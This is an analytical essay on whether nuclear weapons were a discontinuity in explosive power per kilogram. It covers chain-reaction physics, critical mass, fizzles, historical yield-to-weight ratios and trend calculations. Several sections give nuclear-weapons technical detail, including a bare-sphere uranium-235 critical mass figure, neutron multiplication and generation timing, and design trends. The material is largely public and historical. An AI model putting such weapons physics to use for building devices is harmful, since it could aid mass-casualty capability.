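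### What lies between chemistry and fission

Grace's table of energy sources has a wide gap between chemical fuels and nuclear sources. The best chemical fuel listed, hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, not counting the weight of the oxygen it burns with. The weakest nuclear source listed, tritium decay, releases 583,529 megajoules per kilogram, more than 4,000 times as much. An explosive has to store its energy until it is needed and then release it almost at once. Nature offers energies inside the gap and just above it, but nothing in between does both.

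| Source | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) | How the energy comes out |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 1 | At once, when set off |
| Tritium decay | 140,000 | Half in 12.3 years |
| Hafnium-178 isomer | 320,000 | Half in 31 years |
| Radium-226, first decay only | 500,000 | Half in 1,600 years |
| Uranium-235 fission | 17.7 million | At once, in a chain reaction |
| Lithium-6 deuteride fusion | 64 million | At once, if hot enough |

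Radioactive decay releases a great deal of energy, but ordinary heat and pressure have practically no effect on its rate because they barely disturb the nucleus. A natural alpha particle (a helium nucleus emitted by a heavy atom such as radium) carries about 5 MeV, compared with 200 MeV for fission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Per kilogram, this decay still releases about half a million times the energy of TNT. Much of tritium's decay energy is unusable because antineutrinos carry off about two-thirds of it. A kilogram of tritium gives off only about 300 watts of heat, far less than an electric kettle.

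Fission differs because something outside the nucleus can trigger it. A uranium-235 nucleus must overcome an energy barrier of 5 to 6 MeV to split, and an arriving neutron supplies about that much by joining the nucleus. The neutron has no charge, so the protons do not repel it, and the split releases more neutrons to continue the chain reaction. The lithium reaction of 1932 could not spread this way. Each reaction released 17 MeV, but Smyth notes that such experiments always used far more energy than they produced.

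Nuclei can also store energy without changing into another element. A nucleus that absorbs energy enters an excited state and later releases the energy, usually as gamma rays. Potel puts the lowest rotational states of many heavy nuclei at 50,000 to 200,000 electronvolts. A kilogram of hafnium-178 nuclei with 100,000 electronvolts each would hold about 13,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, well inside the gap in Grace's table. But such states typically last only about a billionth of a second.

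A few excited states, called nuclear isomers, last much longer, and the energy they store varies widely. The lowest-energy isomer known, in thorium-229, is only about 8.4 electronvolts above the normal state, so a kilogram of it would store slightly less energy than a kilogram of TNT. An isomer of hafnium-178, with a half-life of 31 years, stores 2.4 million electronvolts per nucleus, or about 320,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

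In 1999 Carl Collins and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas reported a way to release the hafnium energy early. They aimed X-rays from a dental machine at a tiny sample and measured about 4% more gamma rays than usual. The result attracted money from the US military, but other physicists doubted it, partly because the effect was far larger than nuclear theory allowed. In 2001 a team from Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories repeated the test with a much more intense X-ray source and found no effect. Their upper limit was more than 100,000 times below the effect Collins had reported. His group later reported more positive results, but most nuclear physicists remained unconvinced.

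Even if the 4% effect was real, it would not have been enough to make an explosive. The X-rays came from a machine, and nobody showed that the gamma rays from one hafnium nucleus could trigger the next.

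## Critical mass and whether the first bombs could have been weak

Nuclear explosives could have started out about as strong as RDX and improved from there, even though their fuel has millions of times the energy of TNT per kilogram, because inventors often use a new principle badly at first. Grace raises this possibility, with jet-powered cars as her example. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first record-breaking jet car was only slightly faster than the piston cars.

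The speed records support her claim. John Cobb set the last long-standing piston record in 1947 at 394 miles per hour, according to Fuel Curve's *Time Capsule*. Craig Breedlove's jet-powered Spirit of America reached 407 in 1963, about 3% faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity there, but the rate of progress then rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164.

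Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, gives more examples. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the spot of light from the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. He has not checked the pattern rigorously. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows of.

### The threshold

A neutron released by fission in a lump of uranium-235 may split another nucleus, be absorbed by one without splitting it, or escape through the surface. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) gives an average of 2.6 neutrons released per fission. The chain reaction just sustains itself when k equals 1, which happens when 1.6 of every 2.6 neutrons (62%) escape or are absorbed without causing fission.

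Most of the neutrons wasted in a small lump escape through its surface. A neutron in uranium-235 travels about 17 centimeters on average before it causes a fission, so it usually leaves a small lump first. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times as many nuclei but only four times as much surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass, the amount at which k reaches 1, is about 52 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235.

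Below the critical mass, every chain dies out. If k is 0.9, one fission leads to an average of ten in total, including itself, and if k is 0.99 it leads to a hundred. The MAUD Committee (1941), which studied the feasibility of a bomb for the British government, emphasized that such quantities were perfectly safe. Above the critical mass, the number of fissions keeps growing until something stops it. (This threshold is also the basis of an analogy for sudden gains in AI, which Grace separates from the historical jump in explosive power.)

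### Eighty doublings

Suppose k is 2, so the number of fissions doubles with each generation. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. A chain reaction that starts with a single fission splits nearly all of them in about 81 generations, because 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Each generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, so the whole chain takes less than a millionth of a second.

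Half of the energy comes from the last generation and 99% from the last seven. If the reaction stops slightly early, the explosion is therefore much weaker:

| Doublings short of a full kilogram | Energy released (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17,500 tons |
| 1 | 8,750 tons |
| 5 | 550 tons |
| 10 | 17 tons |
| 15 | 0.5 tons |
| 20 | 17 kilograms |

In a real bomb, k is below 2 and changes during the explosion, so the number of generations is different, but almost all of the energy still comes at the end.

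The energy released by the reaction heats the uranium until it flies apart. As the nuclei spread out, more neutrons pass between them and escape. Once k falls below 1, the chain reaction dies away. In one of Reed's examples, an expansion of about a centimeter is enough.

Reed adapts a rough calculation from Serber's 1943 lectures to show how serious this problem is. For the uranium to take a full microsecond to expand by a centimeter, it can't move faster than 10,000 meters per second. After 66 doublings, a 60-kilogram core has released enough energy to reach that speed, but still less than one ton of TNT would release. A bomb weighing several tons would then be less powerful than the same weight of TNT.

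The uranium barely moves until the last few generations, which take very little time. After releasing the energy of a ton of TNT, a 60-kilogram core would expand at about 12,000 meters per second. In the ten billionths of a second before the next generation, it would move only about a tenth of a millimeter, so the reaction has time for several more doublings. Serber told his audience that it was "just possible for the reaction to occur to an interesting extent".

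Efficiency is the share of the fissile material that splits before the weapon blows itself apart. According to Surf Wiki's *Nuclear weapon yield*, Little Boy's efficiency was about 1.38%, meaning about 0.88 of its 64 kilograms of uranium split.

Even that was far more than Little Boy needed to match its own weight in TNT. The bomb weighed 4.4 tons, and fissioning a quarter of a gram of uranium releases as much energy as 4.4 tons of TNT. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, not directly to the chain reaction. That gap left a lot of room for waste, since Little Boy released only about one five-thousandth of the energy that its weight in fully fissioned uranium would have. But the margin looks much thinner when counted in doublings. At k = 2, the bomb would have only matched its own weight in TNT if the reaction had stopped about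 twelve doublings, or roughly an eighth of a microsecond, earlier.

### Why nobody would start with a weak bomb

Grace argues that people could not have started with weak nuclear weapons. Using less fissile material, making the device smaller or containing the reaction less well might make a bomb weaker for its weight, but each change also wastes more neutrons, and if too many are wasted there is no nuclear explosion. She concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and had worked on them a little each year, they would never have seen a nuclear weapon that was only slightly better than TNT. She is not sure how much weaker the first bombs could have been.

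The physics does not quite support this, because the critical mass sets a minimum amount of material, not a minimum yield. If k is 1.01, for example, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes more than 5,000 generations, which gives the material time to expand and stop the reaction early. Yields can therefore be arbitrarily low. Nuclear energy did have a weak start. The reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 weighed hundreds of tons and at first produced about half a watt, because its operators kept k very close to 1.

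Cost is a better reason to doubt that anyone would have begun with weak bombs. Chemists can test a new explosive a gram at a time, but the MAUD Committee warned that the main principle of the uranium bomb "cannot be tested on a small scale". Even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money, because it would first require producing a critical mass of uranium-235. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that making nuclear weapons weaker or less reliable does not really make them cheaper.

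Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only in large buckets. A person who needs toothpaste will probably buy a bucket and think it a good deal, but it would look like a bad deal if small tubes were also on sale. She suggests that the United States spent so much on the bomb all at once partly because there was no small, cheap version.

### Fizzles and the Davy Crockett

A commenter on Grace's post objected that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily small. If a chain reaction starts too early, it blows the material apart before releasing much energy, which is called a "fizzle". The commenter mentioned a North Korean test so weak that it might have been either a fizzle or a pile of conventional explosives. This was presumably the country's first test, in 2006. US intelligence later found radioactive debris in the air, which pointed to a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. First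 tests are usually stronger. Those of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all exceeded 20 kilotons, although these countries had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

The reader's other example was the Davy Crockett, an American weapon of the early 1960s that a small crew could fire from a jeep. Its yield was equivalent to 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The reader pointed out that the lower figure is less than half the force of the Lochnagar mine, a conventional explosive charge that British troops set off under German lines on the Somme in 1916.

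Another commenter replied that Grace probably meant energy per kilogram, and that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons on that measure. Its warhead weighed 23 kilograms, according to Surf Wiki, so it released about 430 to 870 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The complete projectile weighed about 34.5 kilograms, which lowers the range to about 290 to 580. Either way, it released several times less energy per kilogram than Little Boy but hundreds of times more than any chemical explosive.

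The Davy Crockett is also a poor model for a first bomb. It entered army service in 1961, after more than a hundred American nuclear tests. Its designers had to make it small enough for a few soldiers to handle, and other versions of the warhead yielded up to 1,000 tons. A 20-ton yield requires the fission of only about a gram of plutonium, but the warhead had to contain enough plutonium for a chain reaction. Such a weapon would have been a very poor use of fissile material in 1945, when it was extremely scarce.

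The same commenter also asked whether a weak bomb would have been significantly easier to build. The reply was that if small weapons cost as much as large ones, they might as well not exist. *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget*, a wartime planning document, offers some evidence on this. It says that a device releasing thousands of tons was expected to be much less difficult to predict than other nuclear explosions, presumably much smaller ones. That makes sense because a designer who wants exactly 20 tons has to stop the growing reaction within a few generations of the right moment, but can let it run until the material flies apart if the goal is the largest possible explosion.

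### How weak a first bomb could have been

A first bomb could still have been weak if its design worked badly, and its builders took this possibility seriously. In May 1945 the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists planning the atomic attacks, had to choose the heights at which the bombs would explode, which depended on how powerful they would be. For Fat Man it wanted fuses to cover yields of 700, 2,000 and 5,000 tons of TNT (Target Committee, 1945). At 700 tons, the bomb would still have had about 150 times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram.

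A year earlier, the bomb programme had considered building weak bombs on purpose. Its rule then required a bomb to match at least 1,000 tons of TNT. The head of its ordnance work told General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, that they would have to change this rule if three or more 500-ton bombs could be ready as soon as one probable 10,000-ton bomb. This counts against the claim that weak bombs were out of the question. But each bomb was expected to weigh about 10,000 pounds, so even a 500-ton bomb would have been about 110 times as powerful as TNT for its weight.

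Real fizzles have had somewhat lower yields. In 1953 the first device tested by the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, yielded the equivalent of only about 200 tons of TNT and left part of its tower standing. A bomb of Fat Man's weight with that yield would have been about 43 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

| Bomb | Yield (tons) | Weight (kg) | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) |
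|---|---|---|---|
| Fat Man | 20,000 | 4,700 | 4,300 |
| Little Boy | 15,000 | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| Davy Crockett, warhead only | 10–20 | 23 | 430–870 |
| Fat Man at its lowest planned fuse setting | 700 | 4,700 | 150 |
| 500-ton bomb considered in 1944 | 500 | 4,500 | 110 |
| Fat Man with a 200-ton fizzle | 200 | 4,700 | 43 |

Korzekwa thinks the first bomb was as good as it was partly because the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. Without these pressures, he argues, it would probably have been easier to build at least one test device first, and that device would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

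He may well be right, but a device too heavy for an aircraft to lift could be useless as a weapon and still release far more energy per kilogram than TNT. A 15-kiloton device would have to weigh 15,000 tons, more than many warships, to do no better than TNT. At 100 tons, far too heavy for any bomber of the time, it would still release 150 times as much energy per kilogram. The pressures of war can therefore explain why the first bomb was practical, but they explain much less of the jump in energy per kilogram.

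A reasonable guess for a disappointing but working first bomb is therefore around 100 times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram, about one-fortieth of what Fat Man achieved. That would still have been more than fifty times as powerful per kilogram as the best chemical explosive on record. A worse result was possible, including no nuclear explosion, but it probably would not have led to a long period of slow improvement. A team that had already paid for the factories and the fissile material would have had strong reason to fix the design and try again, and a few more doublings would have been enough to far exceed TNT.

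## Yield-to-weight ratios from Little Boy to the thermonuclear plateau

In the fifteen years after Fat Man, American designers raised the energy per kilogram of nuclear weapons by another factor of about 1,200. The record has hardly changed since 1960.

Most of the American figures in the table come from lists on the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive. Where the lists give a range, the table uses the highest yield and the lowest weight, as Wellerstein does. "Mk" numbers refer to American bombs and "W" numbers to warheads, mostly for missiles.

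| Weapon | Year | Yield (kilotons) | Mass (kg) | Kilotons per kilogram | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy (fission) | 1945 | 15 | 4,400 | 0.0034 | 3,400 |
| Fat Man (fission) | 1945 | 20 | 4,700 | 0.0043 | 4,300 |
| Mk-5 (fission) | 1952 | 120 | 1,370 | 0.088 | 88,000 |
| Mk-18 (fission) | 1953 | 500 | 3,900 | 0.13 | 130,000 |
| Ivy Mike (thermonuclear test device) | 1952 | 10,400 | 74,000 | 0.14 | 140,000 |
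| EC-17 (thermonuclear) | 1954 | 11,000 | 18,000 | 0.61 | 610,000 |
| Mk-15 (thermonuclear) | 1955 | 3,800 | 3,450 | 1.1 | 1.1 million |
| Mk-41 (thermonuclear) | 1960 | 25,000 | 4,800 | 5.2 | 5.2 million |
| Tsar Bomba as tested | 1961 | 50,000 | 27,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 million |
| Tsar Bomba at full design yield | – | 100,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 million |
| W56 (thermonuclear) | 1963 | 1,200 | 270 | 4.4 | 4.4 million |
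| W76 (thermonuclear) | 1978 | 100 | 164 | 0.61 | 610,000 |

### Why Fat Man barely beat Little Boy

About 15% of Fat Man's 6.2 kilograms of plutonium fissioned, compared with about 1.4% of Little Boy's 64 kilograms of uranium. Yet Fat Man's yield-to-weight ratio was only about 25% higher.

The weight of the rest of the bomb explains the difference. Wellerstein estimates that the conventional explosives used to compress Fat Man's plutonium weighed about 2,400 kilograms, half of the bomb's total weight. The outer case weighed about another 1,400 kilograms. Plutonium made up little more than a thousandth of the bomb's mass. If all of it had fissioned, the yield would have been about 118 kilotons and the ratio 0.025, only six times the actual ratio. To exceed that, designers had to make the other parts lighter or add more fissile material.

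Over the next seven years they did both, and also got more energy from the material they used. The Mk-4 of 1949 weighed slightly more than Fat Man and yielded up to 31 kilotons. The Mk-5 yielded up to 120 kilotons at less than a third of Fat Man's weight. In November 1952 the United States tested the design that became the Mk-18, the most powerful pure fission bomb it ever deployed. The Mk-18's yield-to-weight ratio was about 30 times that of Fat Man.

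Taylor, in *Nuclear Testing Is a Pandora's Box* (1986), estimates that the best fission weapons weighed 100 to 200 kilograms for every kilogram of material that fissioned. For both 1945 bombs, the ratio was roughly 5,000 to 1. Taylor puts the yield of pure fission weapons between about 0.0005 and 0.1 kilotons per kilogram of weapon weight. Very small weapons like the Davy Crockett are at the bottom of this rounded range, and the Mk-18 was slightly above the top.

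It is hard to say how much further fission alone could have gone. Taylor writes that how close the best designs came to the limits set by their materials cannot be determined from unclassified information. But a larger fission bomb needs more fissile material, which is harder to keep below the critical mass until use, and no pure fission weapon seems to have yielded much more than 500 kilotons.

### The slow start of fusion

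Ivy Mike exploded two weeks before the test of the Mk-18 design and released about 20 times as much energy. But it weighed an estimated 82 tons, according to Ford (2015), a physicist who worked on the project. If those are short tons (2,000 pounds), Mike's ratio was about 0.14 kilotons per kilogram, almost the same as the Mk-18's. Its liquid deuterium fuel had to stay extremely cold, and no aircraft could have lifted the device with its refrigeration equipment.

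Fusion therefore began much as Grace's jet-powered cars did, barely ahead of the best version of the older technology. Fusion fuel holds only three or four times as much energy per kilogram as uranium, and an inefficient first device could easily waste that advantage. Fission's advantage over chemical explosives was so much larger that early fission bombs could waste most of their fuel and still far outperform them.

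The designers soon removed most of the excess weight. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1954 showed that lithium deuteride, which needs no refrigeration, worked very well. The EC-17, which the United States stockpiled that April as an emergency weapon, had more than four times the yield-to-weight ratio of Ivy Mike. The Mk-15 followed a year later. It weighed about as much as the lightest Mk-6, a fission bomb of the early 1950s, but its maximum yield was 3,800 kilotons, compared with 160 for the Mk-6.

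By 1960 the Mk-41 had about 40 times the yield-to-weight ratio of the Mk-18. This increase is far larger than the energy of the fuel can explain, and came mainly from a much larger share of the weapon reacting. Neither fusion fuel nor uranium-238 has a critical mass, so designers can add more of both without setting off a chain reaction. Fast neutrons from fusion can still split uranium-238, so ordinary uranium adds to the yield instead of only adding weight.

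By a rough calculation, the share of the bomb's mass that reacted was about 0.02% in Fat Man, less than 1% in the Mk-18, and about a fifth in the Mk-41. The Mk-41 figure assumes that half of the bomb's energy came from fission and half from fusion, which would mean that about 700 kilograms of uranium fissioned and 200 to 250 kilograms of fusion fuel reacted.

Nuclear weapons adopted new physics twice, with fission in 1945 and fusion in 1952, but only fission produced a sudden jump in energy per kilogram. Fat Man had more than 2,000 times the energy per kilogram of the best chemical explosive. Better fission bombs then raised the record about 30-fold from 1945 to 1952, and thermonuclear bombs raised it about 40-fold from 1952 to 1960, which is roughly 60% a year in both periods. Fusion seems to have maintained a rate of improvement that fission bombs had already reached but might not have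 sustained for much longer.

The ratios for the mid-1950s are less certain than they appear in the table. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists a yield of 4 to 5 megatons for the Mk-21, a bomb of late 1955, or about 0.6 kilotons per kilogram. A commenter on Wellerstein's *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012) quotes an Air Force history that gives 19 megatons, or about 2.4 kilotons per kilogram. If the Air Force figure is right, much of the gain from fusion came within about three years of Ivy Mike.

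### How firm the record is

The figure of about 5 million times TNT depends on the Mk-41. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) explains that the United States never tested this bomb at full strength and has never formally declassified its exact yield. One document puts the yield at 23 megatons, which would lower the ratio to 4.8 kilotons per kilogram. Tests did show that ratios of this order were possible, since a W56 device reached 4.00 kilotons per kilogram in 1962, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic*.

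The Tsar Bomba, a Soviet bomb designed for 100 megatons, never exploded at full strength. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who ran the project, worried about deaths from fallout, and his team replaced the bomb's uranium-238 with lead for the test of 30 October 1961. This halved both the yield and the yield-to-weight ratio. At full yield the ratio would have been 3.7 kilotons per kilogram. Wellerstein gave 3.43 in 2013, but that does not match his own figures for weight and yield.

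The Tsar Bomba was designed to yield at least three times as much per kilogram as the RDS-202, a bomb of about the same weight that Soviet designers had prepared in 1956. The RDS-202 had an expected yield of 20 to 30 megatons, or roughly 1 kiloton per kilogram. The comparison supports the objection by the Tsar Bomba's makers that they had done more than add fuel. American officials had concluded that the Soviet Union had merely scaled up an ordinary hydrogen bomb, and Leonid Feoktistov, a weapon scientist at a rival Soviet laboratory, also thought it was just bigger and heavier.

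The ratio also depends on what counts as the weapon, which matters when judging how close the designers came to a ceiling. The American B53 bomb yielded 9 megatons, or 2.2 kilotons per kilogram. The W53, a missile warhead with the same yield but without a bomb's parachutes and casing, yielded 3.2 kilotons per kilogram. The difference is larger for the B61, a much smaller bomb. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a paper on destroying asteroids with nuclear explosives, puts the nuclear part of one version at about 80 kilograms and 340 kilotons, or just over 4 kilotons per kilogram. The whole bomb weighs about 320 kilograms, which lowers the ratio to about 1.

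### Was six the limit?

In a 1987 article, Taylor put the yield of the best thermonuclear weapons at about 6 kilotons per kilogram. He wrote that this was probably near the practical limit, mainly because a weapon always blows itself apart before all of its fuel can react.

The American weapon laboratories were more hopeful, at least at times. Wellerstein's articles give several of their estimates for very large bombs:

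| Date of estimate | Yield (megatons) | Weight (kg) | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1958 | 60 | 11,300 | 5.3 |
| October 1961 | 100 | 13,600 | 7.35 |
| October 1961 | 50 | 9,100–11,300 | 4.4–5.5 |
| 1962 | 50 | 4,500 | 11 |
| April 1963 | 50–65 | 15,900 | 3.1–4.1 |

The figure of 11 came after Operation Dominic, a series of more than 30 American tests in 1962. Three of them were of a new concept called Ripple, which John Nuckolls had developed at the Livermore laboratory. Its details are still secret, but it was expected to produce a great deal of fusion energy from a fairly light weapon. However, the 1962 estimate came with a warning that the bomb might be impractically wide, and its low weight would be of little benefit if it didn't fit into an aircraft.

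The laboratories promised the best yield-to-weight ratios for the designs they had tested least. In March 1963 the Defense Department asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry and that the laboratories could build without further nuclear tests. The easiest option was an enlarged Mk-41, which is the last estimate in the table. Its ratio would have been lower than that of the Mk-41 itself.

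Designers could probably have exceeded 6 kilotons per kilogram, although probably no one did. The Ripple tests make a somewhat higher ratio plausible. A ratio of 11 is possible but unproven, and would only have doubled the record. A second jump like that of 1945 was impossible, because even lithium deuteride alone, reacting completely, would release only about 12 times as much energy per kilogram as the Mk-41.

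### Why the designers stopped

Total yield has no comparable ceiling. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi argued against developing the hydrogen bomb, warning that its destructive power had "no inherent limit." In July 1954 Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, told government advisers about a design for 10,000 megatons. Rabi dismissed the idea as an advertising stunt. At 6 kilotons per kilogram, the bomb would have weighed about 1,700 tons.

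At the same meeting Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, took the opposite view. He thought deliverable bombs of about three megatons already met roughly all of the country's need for high yields, and that new designs should mostly be smaller. The Mk-15 had not yet entered service, and the record yield-to-weight ratio would still rise by most of an order of magnitude.

The Air Force disagreed, and for several years it pressed for a 60-megaton bomb. One argument was that a bomb that might land miles from its target had to be very powerful to destroy it. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* describes a 1957 meeting at which Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, defended high yields on these grounds. President Eisenhower replied that a 40-megaton bomb would do only about half again as much damage as a 10-megaton one. His figure is right for the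 distance the blast reaches, but the area would be about 2.5 times as large.

More accurate missiles later weakened Strauss's argument. A warhead of a few hundred kilotons that lands close to a buried or reinforced target can do the damage that once took several megatons. Missiles could also carry several warheads aimed at different places, which made many small weapons more useful than one large one.

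Dividing weight among several smaller warheads can increase the area destroyed. Seventeen W56 warheads weighed slightly less than a single Mk-41 and had about four-fifths of its yield, but they could flatten more than twice the area if spread out so that their circles of damage did not overlap. Counting the heat shields that missile warheads need would narrow the gap, and the W56's missile carried only one warhead. Still, a military planner had good reason to prefer the W56 despite its lower yield-to-weight ratio.

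Public fear of fallout had been growing for years and, according to the National Security Archive, had produced antinuclear movements around the world. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Underground tests could continue, but not at very high yields, because the fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, which is greater than the depth of any mine. Since the highest yield-to-weight ratios came from large weapons, the treaty made those ratios very difficult to improve.

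In Wellerstein's account, the American government had to choose between the treaty and the superbombs. Its professed lack of interest in such bombs was partly for show. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had approved the request for a very large bomb in March, told Congress a few months later that the country had no great interest in them, but his department privately still believed that they were much better for destroying deeply buried bunkers. The government kept oversized bomb casings ready for about a decade in case the treaty broke down. Sandia, the laboratory that had developed the casings, gave the transporter for one of them to NASA in 1976.

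Another treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) concludes from revised estimates of Soviet tests that compliance with treaty limits had constrained the country's strategic warheads.

Test bans can explain why the record did not rise, but not why the ratio fell. The United States replaced the Mk-41 with the B53, which had less than half its yield-to-weight ratio. Later missile warheads also had much lower ratios than the W56. The W87, which entered service in 1986, weighs about 200 to 270 kilograms, roughly as much as the W56 or a little less, but yields only 300 kilotons. Its designers used an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident and a core built to withstand fire. These safety features probably reduced the yield somewhat, and better accuracy made the reduction easier to accept.

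The W76 has an even lower ratio, 0.61 kilotons per kilogram. It is small enough for a submarine's missile to carry up to fourteen, but parts that release no energy make up a larger share of a small warhead's weight. If its 100 kilotons came equally from fission and fusion, only about 4 of its 164 kilograms would react. (Wellerstein estimates about 7, but his figures for the energy of the two fuels imply 4.) The warhead's weight is also uncertain. Another commenter on his 2013 article cites Soviet intelligence data that put it at 91.7 kilograms, which would raise the ratio to about 1.1.

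A slightly weaker version, the W76-1, now accounts for about 1,500 of the roughly 1,900 warheads that Atomic Archive's *United States Nuclear Forces* lists for American submarines. IPFM's *Design of a modern thermonuclear weapon* puts modern warheads in general at about one kilogram per kiloton, compared with about 300 for the bombs of 1945. The Mk-41 weighed only about a fifth of a kilogram per kiloton.

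## The size of the jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts estimates that Fat Man arrived about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram. The figure depends on only three data points: black powder in about 800, hexanitrobenzene in 1942 and Fat Man in 1945. AI Impacts left out many explosives made between the first two because they would not change the result. It took its ratings from Wikipedia and an online timeline of explosives.

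The calculation assumes exponential progress, meaning that explosives improved by the same percentage every year. The investigation generally treats trends as linear unless they curve upward, and leans towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases.

### Reproducing the figure

The relative effectiveness factor is 0.55 for black powder and 1.8 for hexanitrobenzene, so the record rose 3.27-fold in 1,142 years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3.27 (1.186) by 1,142 gives a growth rate of 0.00104, or about 0.1% a year. At that rate, explosive power doubles roughly every 670 years.

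AI Impacts rates Fat Man at 4,500 times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram, which is 2,500 times its rating for hexanitrobenzene. At the earlier growth rate, an increase of that size would take about 7,540 years (the natural logarithm of 2,500, 7.82, divided by the growth rate). Subtracting the three years that had passed since 1942 leaves a discontinuity of about 7,500 years. Using ratings of 0.5 for black powder and 1.85 for hexanitrobenzene gives about 6,800 years instead, so rounding differences in the ratings are enough to explain why this result differs from the published figure.

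Grace (2015) earlier estimated the jump at about 6,000 years of progress. Explosive power per kilogram had doubled fewer than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once with the bomb. Two doublings in 1,100 years is one every 550 years, and eleven doublings at that rate would take 6,050 years. The more exact figures, 1.7 doublings before the bomb and 11.3 with it, again give 7,500 years.

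At 0.1% growth a year, chemical explosives would have reached their ceiling, about 12 times TNT, in about 1,800 years and then stopped improving, so none of these figures is a forecast of when chemists would have matched Fat Man.

### How far the answer moves

The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time. The middle column gives the improvement over the previous record, and the last column gives the size of the discontinuity.

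| Version of the calculation | Improvement | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Man against chemical explosives, 800–1942 | 2,500 times | 7,500 |
| Little Boy instead of Fat Man | 1,900 times | 7,300 |
| A disappointing first bomb, at 100 times TNT | 56 times | 3,900 |
| A 200-ton fizzle in a bomb of Fat Man's weight | 24 times | 3,100 |
| Fat Man against a whole Grand Slam bomb | 6,800 times | 8,500 |
| Fat Man's plutonium only, without the rest of the bomb | 1.8 million times | 14,000 |
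| Trend starting with nitroglycerin in 1847 | 2,500 times | 4,800 |
| Trend starting with black powder in 1845 | 2,500 times | 640 |
| Linear trend, 800–1942 | 2,500 times | 4.1 million |

A weaker first bomb would have made little difference to the size of the jump in years. A fizzle would have had about a hundredth of Fat Man's explosive power but would still have been three thousand years ahead of the trend, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the improvement, which shrinks much more slowly than the improvement itself.

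The comparison with a whole conventional bomb is rougher than the others because it assumes that complete bombs had been improving at the same rate as bare explosives, and there is no long data series to check this. Leaving out hexanitrobenzene, whose date is doubtful, barely changes the main result. If the last chemical record was PETN, from the 1890s, with a factor of 1.66, the discontinuity is about 7,800 years.

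The trend's starting year matters far more. A trend starting in 1847 makes the jump equal to 4,800 years of earlier progress, while starting in 1845 makes it 640. The earlier start includes the move from black powder to nitroglycerin, which nearly tripled the record. Spreading that one advance over the next century makes chemical explosives appear to improve by 1.2% a year, compared with 0.16% without it.

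Neither start is clearly better. A chemist in 1940 might reasonably have looked only at the era of modern chemistry and ignored the thousand years in which black powder had no serious rival. But it is a matter of taste whether to count nitroglycerin as that era's first advance or as its starting point, and the choice changes the answer more than sevenfold.

The linear version gives a very large number because it has the record rising by the same small amount each year, about 0.0011 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts says that a linear trend, or an exponential one without the early gunpowder point, still gives over three thousand years, which greatly understates the linear result. Even a 10% chance that the linear trend is right would make the probability-weighted average more than 400,000 years.

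The size of the discontinuity also changes if it is calculated from energy instead of relative effectiveness. Hexanitrobenzene holds 7.0 megajoules per kilogram and black powder holds 3.0, a smaller difference than the one between their effectiveness factors. The growth rate therefore falls to 0.07% a year, and the discontinuity rises to about 10,600 years of earlier progress, although Fat Man's lead over hexanitrobenzene is almost the same.

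### Why a slow trend gives a large number

The number of years is found by dividing the logarithm of the improvement by the earlier growth rate. When that rate is close to zero, a small error in it has a large effect on the result. If explosives had improved by 0.05% a year instead of 0.1%, the discontinuity would double to about 15,000 years.

Even a small improvement equals many years of progress on such a trend. An explosive 12% stronger than hexanitrobenzene would have counted as a large discontinuity if it had appeared in 1945. Octanitrocubane would count as a discontinuity of about 200 years among chemical explosives if its predicted strength is right.

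Other cases in the AI Impacts investigation show how weakly the number of years reflects the size of an improvement:

| Event | Record | Improvement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | 1.8 times | about 10,000 |
| Fat Man, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 2,500 times | about 7,000 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 78 times | 1,335 |
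| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 35 times | about 500 |
| Pellets fired from a rocket, 1957 | Altitude | 640 times | 35 |

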